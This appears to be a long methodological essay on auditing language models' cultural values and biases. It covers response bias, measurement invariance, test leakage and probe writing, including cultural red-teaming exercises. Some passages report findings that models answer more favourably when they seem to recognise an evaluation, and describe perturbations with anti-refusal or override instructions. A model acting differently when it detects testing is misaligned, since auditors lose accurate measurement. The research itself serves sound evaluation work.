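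Sühr and colleagues also ran a small test of invariance. Among 470 people, the item about being "inventive" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36 per cent of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the runs are repeated answers from one model, and the small changes in one person's answers over 100 tests wouldn't reproduce the differences between 470 people either. The researchers accept that treating a model as a population is disputable.

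Comparing many models avoids this problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, treating each as one respondent, and compared them with 20,993 people. They separated the trait's influence on an answer from that of response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the question.

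Reversed items make it possible to separate the trait from response bias. Suppose a model averages 3.8 on the ordinary neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reversed ones, before any flipping. Half the difference between these averages, 0.2, is the trait's distance from the midpoint of 3. The mean of the two averages is 3.6, which is 0.6 above the midpoint, so the response bias is 0.6. The model's high average on the ordinary items therefore comes mostly from a tendency to choose high numbers rather than from neuroticism.

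Across many respondents, a real trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while a bias pushes them in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues convert the correlation ρ between the averages into the share of systematic variation that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which means bias accounted for 9 per cent of the variation between people and 84 per cent of the variation between models. Across the five traits in the inventory, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models.

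The figures of 81 to 90 per cent describe differences between models, not the share of any one model's answer, and they would also be high if the models had very similar traits and only modest biases. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the bias is not simply a habit of agreeing. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), which shares four authors with the robot-arm comparison, had earlier found a bias towards agreement in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whereas *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" whether or not that meant agreeing.

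Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk-taking, some of them behavioural tasks, bringing the total to 29 instruments. Researchers often take consistent answers within a questionnaire as a sign that it measures something real. Among models, that consistency depended almost entirely on the share of reversed items, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 among people. The models looked highly consistent when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but the consistency disappeared when half were reversed.

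More capable models showed less bias. On a subset of the instruments, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for ten commercial ones, including Claude and GPT-5.4 models, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The problem is therefore smaller for auditors of the best current systems than the figure of 81 to 90 per cent suggests, but it remains.

The study covered personality and risk, but cultural probes can have the same weakness. The cultural map includes ratings of how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, and a high number is the liberal answer to both. A model that tends to pick high numbers will therefore look tolerant. GYROval's fixed option order creates the same problem for two-way choices, which auditors can easily fix by swapping the options in half of the probes. For rating scales, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on half of the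 items, but they haven't tested this. Reversing it on every item didn't help.

Sühr and colleagues would rather have researchers design new tests for the ways models actually differ, but that may not be enough either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire that avoids human phrases such as "I feel". Its designers asked each model every item 30 times and still found a gap between what models reported about themselves and how they behaved.

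### Whether comparisons need strict invariance

Survey researchers disagree about how much invariance a comparison between countries needs. Much of the argument concerns emancipative values, an index that Christian Welzel developed from the self-expression axis of the cultural map. Its 12 items cover four areas: autonomy (the qualities people want in children), choice (whether they accept divorce, abortion and homosexuality), equality between men and women, and the people's voice in decisions.

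Sokolov tested the index across ten cultural zones and found that it fails even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one item had a very low, negative or statistically insignificant loading. By the usual standard, the index doesn't measure the same thing around the world, and Sokolov concludes that researchers shouldn't use it to compare countries. The exception was choice, which passed a less strict, approximate test across all the countries in the survey.

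Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reject the standard. They say that the index describes societies, not individual personalities, and that a person who scores high on one part of it need not score high on the others. A city's liveability score can similarly add up parks, rents and clean air without assuming that these rise together. Welzel and Inglehart judge the index by whether it predicts other things. They report that their value measures explain 60 to 80 per cent of the differences between countries in areas such as economic development and institutional performance.

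They also expect individual errors to cancel out in a national average. Sokolov replies that a mistranslation or a national habit of choosing extreme answers affects everyone in a country, so averaging doesn't remove it. If it affects several questions, it can also make them look more closely related than they are. This is right in principle, but the effect was small in the one case Sokolov could measure. Correcting the choice items for such errors changed their correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country from −0.50 to −0.44.

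In a later round of the debate, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Non-invariance?* that much of the apparent failure of invariance is a mathematical artefact. If almost everyone in a country rates the importance of God at 10 out of 10, the answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate with anything, however well people understand the question. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) called several of their key arguments statistically and conceptually wrong. They added that using outside predictions to validate a score already assumes that the score is comparable. Welzel and two colleagues defended their position in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*.

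The point about arithmetic shows that a failed invariance test doesn't prove misunderstanding, but people may still have understood the questions differently. An index can also predict prosperity quite well while being wrong about particular countries. Welzel's standard seems defensible for a broad claim about a hundred societies, but an auditor who says that a model is 0.20 units from Finland and a little further from Finland's neighbours needs something much closer to scalar invariance.

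Welzel's defence is also harder to apply to models, because the predictions that support the index are about countries. Researchers could look for similar links between a model's survey answers and its behaviour, but early results are poor. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which the correlation between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task was below 0.3.

An auditor who agrees with Sokolov could limit the audit to the choice items, which are the most comparable across countries. However, two of the three, on homosexuality and abortion, are the questions that Llama 3.1 8B did not answer under any of 30 prompts.

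## How a fixed handcrafted set misleads

An audit score summarises a few hundred answers, but readers usually take it as a description of the model's behaviour in general. Even when a probe passes every test of invariance, that inference can fail in four ways, which people often lump together as "contamination" or "overfitting".

| Failure | What has happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
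| Leakage | The model's training data contained the probes or their answers | Copies in the training data, or a drop on fresh probes that is larger for models trained after the set came out |
| Tuning | The developer trained the model on the set or on close imitations of it | Gains that disappear when the auditor tests the same quality in another format |
| Selection | The developer scored many versions on the set and released the best one | The released version falls back on a second, unused set, while the rejected versions don't |
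| Poor coverage | The probes differ from what users ask | A different score on prompts drawn from real use, even for models older than the set |

When a model scores lower on reworded questions, it may have memorised the originals, or the new questions may be harder. Suppose its score falls from 80 to 65 per cent. An auditor can check by giving both versions to models whose training ended before the original questions were published. If their scores also fall by 15 points, memorisation is unlikely to explain the drop. If they fall by only 3, the difference in difficulty leaves about 12 points unexplained.

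A handcrafted set can have poor coverage even when the developer has never seen it. Coverage can also remain poor after a developer tries in good faith to fix a problem. For example, some debiased image models still fail on prompts found by a search.

### The score as an estimate

What an auditor would like to know is the model's average behaviour over everything that its users ask:

true score = Σ p(x) · s(x)

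Here x is a prompt, p(x) is its share of users' requests, and s(x) is the model's average score on it. The audit score is a plain average over the n probes in the set:

audit score = (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ)

A model's score on a set of probes is a fair estimate of how it would score on users' requests if the auditor drew the probes at random from those requests. A handcrafted set contains only what its writers thought of, and writing more probes of the same kind doesn't remove the error this causes.

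The mix of subjects in a test set can by itself change the overall result. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models, which developers use during training to score a chatbot's possible answers. One of the tests was StereoSet, which covers stereotypes about race, profession, gender and religion, so the results concern social bias rather than culture. Converted from log-odds to percentages, the model Skywork-8B preferred the less stereotyped of two sentences 49 per cent of the time overall, which is close to neutral, but 57 per cent of the time for race and 42 per cent for professions. The overall score reflects StereoSet's mix of subjects, in which nearly half the pairs are about race. Someone who wanted to use the model for career advice would care more about the score for professions.

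Chance adds a further error. For yes-or-no probes, the usual 95 per cent margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 independent probes and a score p near 50 per cent, the margin is about 7 points either way. But writers often produce 200 probes by taking 20 templates and filling each one with ten countries. If a model misreads the template "How should a guest in ___ refuse more food?", it will probably get several of the ten countries wrong together. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent probes the set is worth:

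effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of probes per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. With ten probes per template and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 probes give only as much information as 200 / 5.5, or about 36, independent probes. The margin of error grows to about 16 points, so a score of 60 per cent is compatible with a true score between 44 and 76.

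Adding more countries to each template barely helps. With 100 countries per template, the set would have 2,000 probes but would still be only as informative as about 40 independent ones. Writing 200 different templates with one country each would bring the margin of error back to 7 points.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and an auditor would have to estimate the real one from the answers. A simpler method is to resample whole groups of related probes instead of single probes and see how much the score varies. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did this for a measure of how consistently a model favours one gender across occupations, because each occupation supplied two test items. Skywork-8B scored 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.73.

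The difference between two models' scores is often more certain than these margins suggest. If both models answer the same probes, a template that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other, so part of the error cancels out in the comparison.

### What a change of template can do

The formula treats templates as a sample from many possible ones, so it matters how much they differ. As Kumar recounts, Seshadri and colleagues in 2022 and Selvam and colleagues in 2023 showed that small changes to templates and test items could alter a bias test's conclusions even when the items' meaning stayed the same.

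Ghazaryan and Dönmez give a much larger recent example, though it comes from a test of ethical reasoning. Each item has two scenarios, and the reward model should give the more pleasant one a higher score. The original template asked "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" and presented the scenario as the reply. Five leading models got between 41.7 and 58.5 per cent right, about the same as guessing. When the researchers changed the request to "Describe, in the first person, a situation that a person would find pleasant," the same models got between 69.3 and 78.7 per cent right.

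The first template asked a yes-or-no question, and a scenario is a strange reply to one. The second template repaired the probe, but nothing in the first set of scores showed that it was broken. An auditor who had run only the first template could have reported that INF-ORM-70B, the top model on a standard benchmark, couldn't recognise a pleasant situation.

The changes on the bias tests were smaller. Adding an instruction to continue the text changed between 13 and 23 per cent of the decisions on StereoSet's pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. InternLM2-7B went from choosing the anti-stereotyped sentence 59 per cent of the time to 45 per cent, so its overall preference switched to the stereotyped one. The overall results for three of the other four models hardly changed, and the direction of the models' preferences on gender, profession and race stayed the same wherever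 it had been clear.

On WinoGender, which compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun, adding an instruction changed 9 to 32 per cent of the models' decisions. Some of these changes are numerical noise, because changing only the batch size, with identical text, changed 2 to 20 per cent of decisions.

A template can also make little difference. Kumar scored StereoSet's sentences with and without their fill-in-the-blank template, and scores were lower outside English both times. The number of statistically reliable drops went only from 41 to 37 out of 70.

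To make models fail, *FLEX* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) altered questions from three social-bias tests, including StereoSet, in which the right answer is always "Not enough information". It added a persona, an instruction that discourages refusal, or a change such as a typo, a synonym or a paraphrase. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 36.5 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 84.8 to 78.4 per cent.

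These figures exaggerate what ordinary users would see, because the team kept only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered fairly in their plain form, and then chose a change that made it fail in at least three of five attempts. Instructions meant to override safety training had almost no effect on GPT-4o, but its accuracy fell from 79.3 to 65.4 per cent on the questions with typos, synonyms and paraphrases. Some of the paraphrases pressed the model to choose between two biased options, so this drop can't be attributed to harmless rewording alone.

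Two tests of supposedly the same bias can also disagree. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet. Across 16 reward models, the sizes of the two biases correlated at only 0.38, which was not statistically significant. Neither test alone covers enough to support a claim about "gender bias", and the same is probably true of a cultural score based on questions about food.

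### Looking for leaked probes

Leakage is easiest to establish when a developer publishes the training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a dataset that was supposed to contain reworded questions only from the training portions of 25 standard tests. Outside readers found that it also contained questions from the evaluation set of GPQA, a difficult science test, in English and in machine-translated German. The model's score on the hardest part of GPQA had risen gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the training data, so nobody could have spotted the leak from the scores.

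Leakage sometimes has a larger effect. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports that full leakage of test sets late in training substantially affected final scores. It also reports that some filters meant to select high-quality text increased the proportion of leaked test questions.

Outsiders have to infer leakage in closed models from the models' answers. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that the statistical signals used for this can be weak in modern models. Translation makes leakage even harder to detect, which is a particular problem for cultural sets that exist in a dozen languages. One common check hides part of a test item and sees whether the model can reproduce the original words. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) tried this check on models that had learned test questions in another language.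 These models reproduced the original wording less often than a clean model did, so the check would have missed the leakage.

An auditor can instead reword the question, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that paraphrases, translations and online discussions of test questions can also end up in training data. A model trained on those may do well on the reworded question too.

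There is much less direct evidence of leakage for cultural sets. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles checks of seven multilingual tests, none of which is about culture. All seven models checked on FLORES, a translation test, showed signs of contamination, as did seven of ten on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers of BLEnD's competition suspected that models had learned the published answers. They could test this by having new questions written by the same procedure, getting five local people to answer each one, and comparing how far older and newer models' scores drop on the new questions.

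They would also have to separate leakage from learning. A model trained on many texts about Basque sport should do well on questions about it. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a measure that gives nearly 100 per cent for text a model was trained on directly, but can reach 60 per cent for text that resembles its training data. A middling result could therefore come from training on the subject rather than on the test questions.

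A model can also learn the pattern of correct answers in a test without seeing any of its items. *DCR* (2025) gives the example of a training text that says 70 per cent of the labels in a test are "neutral". In FLEX the pattern has no exceptions, so a model that always answered "Not enough information" would score 100 per cent. In the ambiguous half of BBQ, another social-bias test, the correct answer is likewise "unknown".

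*HALF* (2025) reports that Claude 4 had a bias score of exactly 0.0 in four of the 11 categories of BBQ's ambiguous questions, whose text doesn't identify the right person. All four involve gender or race, and the paper gives improved training as the likely reason. Claude 4 would also score 0.0 if it had learned to answer "unknown" whenever a question resembled BBQ. Questions whose text does identify the right person would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned to answer "unknown" would get them wrong.

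### Training on the survey

Developers who want a model to match a country's values sometimes train it on survey answers. If an auditor then tests the model with the same survey, a better score may show only that the training worked on that survey. Three studies have tested how far the gains extend beyond the survey, with mixed results.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others. Each prompt described a real respondent from one of 12 countries, and the model had to predict that person's answer. After training, accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent for Tulu 3 70B and from 38.4 to about 53 per cent for two versions of Qwen 3.5 9B.

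A rule that always gave each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6 per cent. Qwen did no better, so its score is not evidence of learning that goes beyond the training questions. Tulu did beat the rule, but its answers varied half as much as people's did, and for Nigeria only 11 per cent as much. An auditor who compared only averages would have approved a model whose simulated Nigerians nearly all agreed with each other. Ziaei also rewarded Qwen for matching the distribution of human answers. Its accuracy rose by 9 points, but the spread of its answers fell to 21 per cent of the human spread.

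The test questions came from the same survey, so the test required little generalisation. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the learning carried over to a different task. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers from ten linguistic and cultural groups, then asked them to judge whether texts were offensive in each group. The chat version's average score fell from 30.0 to 28.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, even though it gave fewer unusable answers than before. The version without chat training rose from 23.8 to 27.2, but it also gave fewer unusable answers, and the researchers attribute the gain to better instruction-following.

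I don't think this failure is much evidence about the values the models learned, because knowing how important family is to Koreans doesn't help much in recognising a Korean insult.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, chose a more closely related task. They trained three small open models to give low ratings to statements about one value, such as security or achievement, without changing their other ratings. They then asked the models to judge personal conflicts that people had posted on Reddit. As a control, they trained copies on the same questions with no ratings changed.

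Judgements moved in the expected direction for most values, with an average shift of 5 per cent for Falcon3 7B and 18.5 per cent for Qwen3 8B on the team's measure. The measure gives some credit for moving to a neutral verdict, so these figures are rather generous. The exception was conformity, where training changed the survey ratings but the judgements of all three models moved slightly in the wrong direction. Many cultural probes test something close to conformity, including the one about waiting for the eldest to eat, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model with a new survey score will give different advice.

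### The best of twenty versions

Picking the best-scoring version of a model can inflate its score even if no version has trained on the probes. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good versions, each with a true score of 50 per cent, and tests them all on 200 independent probes. By luck, the best will score about 57 per cent on average. If the 200 probes come from 20 templates, as in the earlier example, the best will score about 65 per cent. These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. Versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller.

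This kind of selection can happen across a whole field when a test is popular. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) calls BBQ the standard for evaluating fairness in language models and lists about ten studies that used it, most of them to judge a method of improving models. If researchers keep the methods that do well on BBQ, they will partly be selecting methods that suit its questions. The list doesn't show whether this has happened, or how much.

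Measuring it would require scores for the rejected versions, which usually only the developer has. A developer could at least publish how many versions it scored and how the version it chose did on a set it hadn't used to make the choice. The same disclosure would be useful for cultural tests, whose developers can also choose among versions.

### Probes that look like tests

People sometimes answer questionnaires to make a good impression, and models can produce the same pattern. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) varied how many personality questions models saw and concluded that the models could infer when they were being evaluated. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 were among those that gave more socially desirable answers. Paraphrasing or reordering the questions did not remove the effect.

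The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites work in which models avoided endorsing less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts. If the same is true of cultural values, a set made up of survey questions would miss some of them, because it includes only direct questions, which draw the most presentable answers.

These studies concern personality and general values, and the evidence on culture is indirect. Choi and colleagues found that models detected far fewer breaches of custom when the customs were embedded in longer tasks, but long tasks are also harder, so the drop doesn't show that models had recognised the short prompts as tests. An auditor could test for this by asking about the same custom in two prompts of equal length, one laid out as a questionnaire and the other as a user's request.

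Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, offer a method that a cultural auditor could borrow. They give a model the same questionnaire twice, once telling it to answer honestly and once telling it to make a good impression, and measure how much its answers change. They also built a questionnaire from pairs of statements that sound about equally desirable. For a cultural set, people from each country would have to judge what sounds desirable there.

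### Fixed, withheld and rotating sets

A fixed public set still has advantages. One is that outsiders can inspect it and find mistakes by rerunning an analysis on the same data. Kumar describes three coding errors that are easy to make with StereoSet and BBQ, including reading StereoSet's labels backwards. When Kumar put the labelling errors back into the analysis, English appeared slightly anti-stereotypical and no difference between languages was reliable. Ghazaryan and Dönmez likewise found that over half of their pairs in one part of the ethics test joined unrelated texts. With proper pairs and a better template, models that had seemed close to guessing scored above 95 per cent.

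A fixed set is also much better for comparisons over time. If an auditor gives an unchanged model the same 200 probes a year later, its score should barely move. If the auditor replaces all 200 with new independent probes, chance alone could move the score by about 10 points, or by about 23 if the probes come in templates as before. Variation that large would hide a real improvement of 5 points.

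Withholding the probes slows leakage but doesn't rule it out. Branco and colleagues share Tuguesice-PT only on justified request. An auditor who tests a commercial model through its maker's servers still has to send the company every question, though not the gold answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that even restricted sets can reach a model indirectly, for example when it trains on another model's output.

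Secrecy also makes it harder for the people whose culture a test describes to criticise it. Readers of BLEnD could find the question about Thanksgiving in China and object to it, but a Portuguese reader who suspects that Tuguesice-PT has too many questions about kings must persuade its owners to share it before they can check.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compromises by publishing only half of its questions. It has 500 questions about local knowledge in each of 31 languages, and developers can get scores on the hidden half only by submitting a model. The public questions come from the most visited Wikipedia pages and the hidden ones from the least visited, to test whether a model's knowledge extends to obscurer subjects. A model that does much better on the public half may therefore have seen those questions before, or it may know less about obscure subjects.

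A random split would avoid this, but with 250 questions in each half, a single language could still show a gap of about 8 points by chance.

An auditor could also rotate the probes, replacing a quarter of them each year, publishing the retired ones, and using the rest to link one year's scores to the next. Outsiders could eventually inspect every probe, but only after it had affected a published score. The auditor would have to keep paying people in every country to write new questions, and check that each year's batch was about as hard as the last.

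## New probes written by people and language models

An auditor who replaces a quarter of a test set every year needs a steady supply of new probes. People can produce them by questioning a model live or by writing questions with an AI's help. A language model can also draft probes for people to approve or reject. The methods differ mainly in how early someone who knows the culture can influence the probes.

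### Questioning a model live

For *DAKULTUR*, Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025) set up a website where Danish speakers could ask for anything that required an understanding of Danish culture. Three models answered, and the person who wrote the prompt accepted or rejected each answer. In two months, 63 people rated 1,038 answers, which would be 346 prompts if all three models answered every one. Five other Danish speakers then divided up the prompts to check them and found that about 94 per cent depended on Danish culture.

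All three models were small and based on Llama 2 7B. Participants accepted 14 and 15 per cent of the answers from the two models whose only Danish training was on translated instructions, and 42 per cent from SnakModel, which had also been trained on ordinary Danish text. These rates are weak evidence of how today's models would perform, but existing tests could easily have missed the gap. On a question-answering test translated from English, SnakModel scored 64.7 and the others 64.4 and 62.5.

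Some of the prompts would be hard to produce from a template that has to work in every country. One participant asked what you do with a 25-year-old who is single (Danes traditionally throw cinnamon at them), and another asked whether herring can go on French bread.

The choice of participants affects the probes. Women asked more about food, lifestyle and norms, and men more about politics, trivia and geography. Participants avoided morally charged subjects, and most asked for facts instead of describing an awkward situation to see how the model would handle it. A fixed set made from these prompts would therefore measure what a model knows more than how it behaves.

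### Hunting for failures in several countries

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a cultural version that a Singaporean government agency ran in late 2024. The exercise brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. Involving such specialists was unusual. None of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts outside computer science on red-teaming.

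The specialists questioned four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, in English and in a language of their own country. They flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or 60 per cent. In an online round, 308 people flagged 3,104 answers and annotators accepted 1,887, or 61 per cent. These percentages leave out every answer that participants saw and didn't flag, so they don't measure how often the models fail. Participants also earned points for each accepted case, and more if they needed only one prompt, which gave them an incentive to search for bias.

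Annotators accepted 67 per cent of the flagged answers in regional languages but 49 per cent of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But its staff and associates graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded the rest, so stricter grading in English could explain part of the difference.

The exercise was better at finding new things to test. The organisers started from the categories in BBQ, the social-bias test, and asked the specialists which kinds of bias mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants added caste, and participants from five countries prioritised stereotypes about regions. BBQ has no category for either. Much of the rest concerned gender, race, religion and class rather than culture. Gender was the largest category, at 26 per cent of accepted cases.

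One successful prompt asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. These are Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and the pairings match local stereotypes about each group's vices. Someone who didn't know those stereotypes would have seen nothing wrong with the story.

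Other finds need more work before they can serve as probes. When asked whether a person from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang was the prettiest, one model chose Seoul. But Seoul was the first option, and IMDA suspects that models sometimes just pick the first option in questions like this, so an auditor would have to rerun the question with the order changed. The accepted cases can't be used to rank the four models, because participants gave them different prompts. There is also no second round to compare the cases with, because IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) moved on to data leakage.

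Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, organised a similar hunt for harmful pictures from image models with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. After workshops on AI safety, students wrote prompts, looked at 12 pictures for each and submitted the harmful ones. More than 500 people submitted 26,139 prompt-picture pairs. Only 83 of the prompts also appeared in Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online contest with the same interface, whose participants were mostly North American.

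A smaller share of the new prompts mentioned anything specific to a culture (58 per cent, against 74 per cent in the earlier contest), but the references were more varied, with more about food, places, rituals and social relations and fewer about art. Some of this difference may be due to one person, who wrote a large share of the earlier prompts that least resembled the new ones.

Many of the failures didn't fit the harm categories on the submission form. "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery" produced a picture of a white man operating on a sheep, because the model treated the name of a Ghanaian people as the English word for a female sheep. A prompt about Indian children greeting their elders with respect produced a handshake, but the participant expected the children to touch the elders' feet. Other submissions were less clearly failures. One participant objected to a picture of someone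 chewing gum in Singapore because of the law there, but the picture matched the prompt. Someone has to decide what a good picture would show before such a prompt can become a probe.

### Writing with an AI helper

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalTeaming*, tested whether AI suggestions help people to write harder questions. They recruited 45 people, mostly computer science students, for one-hour workshops and randomly assigned each of them to one of two versions of a tool. The procedure, which Chiu and colleagues later used to build CulturalBench, has three steps:

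1. The writer turns a situation from their own culture into a multiple-choice question. In the assisted version, a language model drafts it from a short description.
2. The writer revises the question after seeing which option GPT-3.5 Turbo picks and how confident it is. Everyone gets a list of tricks, such as negating the question. In the assisted version, GPT-4 also suggests specific edits.
3. The writer records the correct answer, the reason for it and how common the custom is.

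Writers took 162 seconds on average with the drafting help and 183 without it, which was not a significant difference. Those who received suggested edits made about seven more revisions, while the others tended to run out of ideas and start a new question. Assisted writers also rated the tool higher for sparking their creativity (4.19 out of 5, against 3.58) and produced more questions that almost every model got wrong.

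The workshops yielded 252 usable questions on 34 cultures, about a third of them on Chinese culture. Nine models averaged 54.3 per cent on the unassisted questions and 51.4 per cent on the assisted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in sets this small. The two strongest models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, did about one point better on the assisted questions. If the suggestions made questions harder, they did so for weaker models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, which scored 61.9 per cent on the unassisted questions and 53.2 per cent on the assisted ones.

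Harder questions aren't necessarily more cultural. One question about what counts as vegetarian in India offered three definitions followed by "All of the above", the correct answer. Only GPT-4 among the models got it right. A model that could recognise each definition as correct might still fail by choosing the first one. Chiu and colleagues found that hard questions often required more reasoning. A writer who keeps revising a question until a model fails may therefore be making it harder to reason through without testing more cultural knowledge.

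### Drafts by a model, approval by people

Researchers have had language models write tests since at least 2022, when Anthropic published a large collection of model-written evaluations and had people check samples of them. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets anyone do this. The user enters a topic, two opposing sides, the languages and the models to audit. A language model then writes a claim that favours one side, and the same claim with the sides swapped.

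Suppose the topic is a family dinner and the sides are serving the eldest first and serving the children first. The user can choose among three rhetorical modes:

- Direct: "Serving the eldest first is better than serving the children first."
- Reasoned: the same claim with a brief justification, such as that it shows respect.
- Persuasive: the same claim after an appeal to authority, such as "It is widely recognized that".

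The user can edit every draft, and only the claims the user confirms go to the audited models, which rate how strongly they agree. Agreement with the original claim counts as +1 and agreement with its mirror image as −1, so a model that agrees with everything averages zero. This removes much of the response bias that distorts ordinary questionnaires. The drafting model is never given the audited models' answers, whereas an automatic search would use them to choose its next prompt.

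Guey and colleagues have applied the tool to workplace subjects, such as female managers and remote work, but not yet to culture. They collected 43,200 answers from ten models in 12 languages, but these cover only six topics, and the repetitions changed the instructions around a claim rather than the claim itself.

The review step also depends on the reviewer's ability, so a user who audits in 12 languages needs someone who can read the drafts in each. Approving the drafts doesn't prevent errors in later steps. The team found that its software had wrongly recorded 4.9 per cent of all answers as neutral because it didn't recognise disagreement written in Russian, Arabic, Bengali or French. The team corrected the scores, but an undetected error like this could be mistaken for a cultural difference between languages.

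Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, instead used a model to write the raw material for probes. Their repository, SCALE, lists dishes, clothes, festivals and other items from 29 countries, which an auditor could put into a template or look for in a model's output. The Google team started with Wikidata. For each country and category, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the items found so far and asked for 30 new ones. They repeated this ten times, adding the new items to the list after each round so that the model wouldn't offer the same famous dishes again.

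To save money, people checked only the 30 per cent of generated items with the least search traffic, on the assumption that invented items would be rare online. This check should catch a dish that doesn't exist, but it is less likely to catch a popular dish assigned to the wrong country. Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the other 70 per cent may contain errors.

Three local annotators judged each checked item, and a single "yes" was enough to keep it. The team chose this lenient rule to protect regional customs. If three in ten annotators would recognise a genuine regional dish, it has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one "yes" from three independent annotators, but only a 22 per cent chance of getting at least two. The rule also lets in more mistakes. If each annotator wrongly accepts a false item 10 per cent of the time, the item is kept 27 per cent of the time, compared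 with 3 per cent under a majority rule.

### Whether a model can ask about what it doesn't know

A language model can't write a question about a cultural detail it has never learned, and it may fill a test with its own clichés. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) tested these objections directly. Native speakers and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote multiple-choice questions in Indonesian and in Sundanese, a language of West Java with 34 million speakers. They worked from the same list of concepts, which people had drawn up.

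In a random sample, 69 per cent of the model's Indonesian questions and 51 per cent of its Sundanese ones had no errors. Most of the Indonesian errors were typos or awkward phrasing, but nearly a third of the Sundanese questions had answer options in the wrong language. The test dates from late 2023, and a current model should write much better Sundanese.

Improving a model's grammar may not improve its choice of subjects for questions. Given the concept of crackers, people wrote about *kerupuk rambak*, one particular kind, while the model generated a question about what crackers are usually made of. The human questions also used more distinct words (8,596 against 6,677), partly because there were about a third more questions. When the researchers had the model adapt English questions to Indonesia, it used the Komodo dragon more than any other substitute concept.

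Models generally scored higher on the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote than on those people wrote. The gap was especially large for MistralOrca, a model trained mainly on English, which suggests that the model-written questions required less local knowledge. The gap was smaller for stronger models. People supplied the concepts, so the test doesn't show how much narrower the questions would have been if the model had chosen the concepts too.

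In SCALE, Gemini had up to 300 attempts at each category in each country, yet people in nine countries still contributed about 200 new items per category for food, clothing and festivals. Gemini may have learned about those items and might recognise many of them if asked, but an auditor who had relied on Wikidata and the model would have had no reason to ask about them.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, made a similar comparison for English reading comprehension. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new versions of two human-written tests, one about quantities and one about negation. Both versions were easier for nearly all of the five models tested. On quantities, the models stayed in the same order. On negation, they didn't:

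| Model | Human-written questions | Model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 79.7% |
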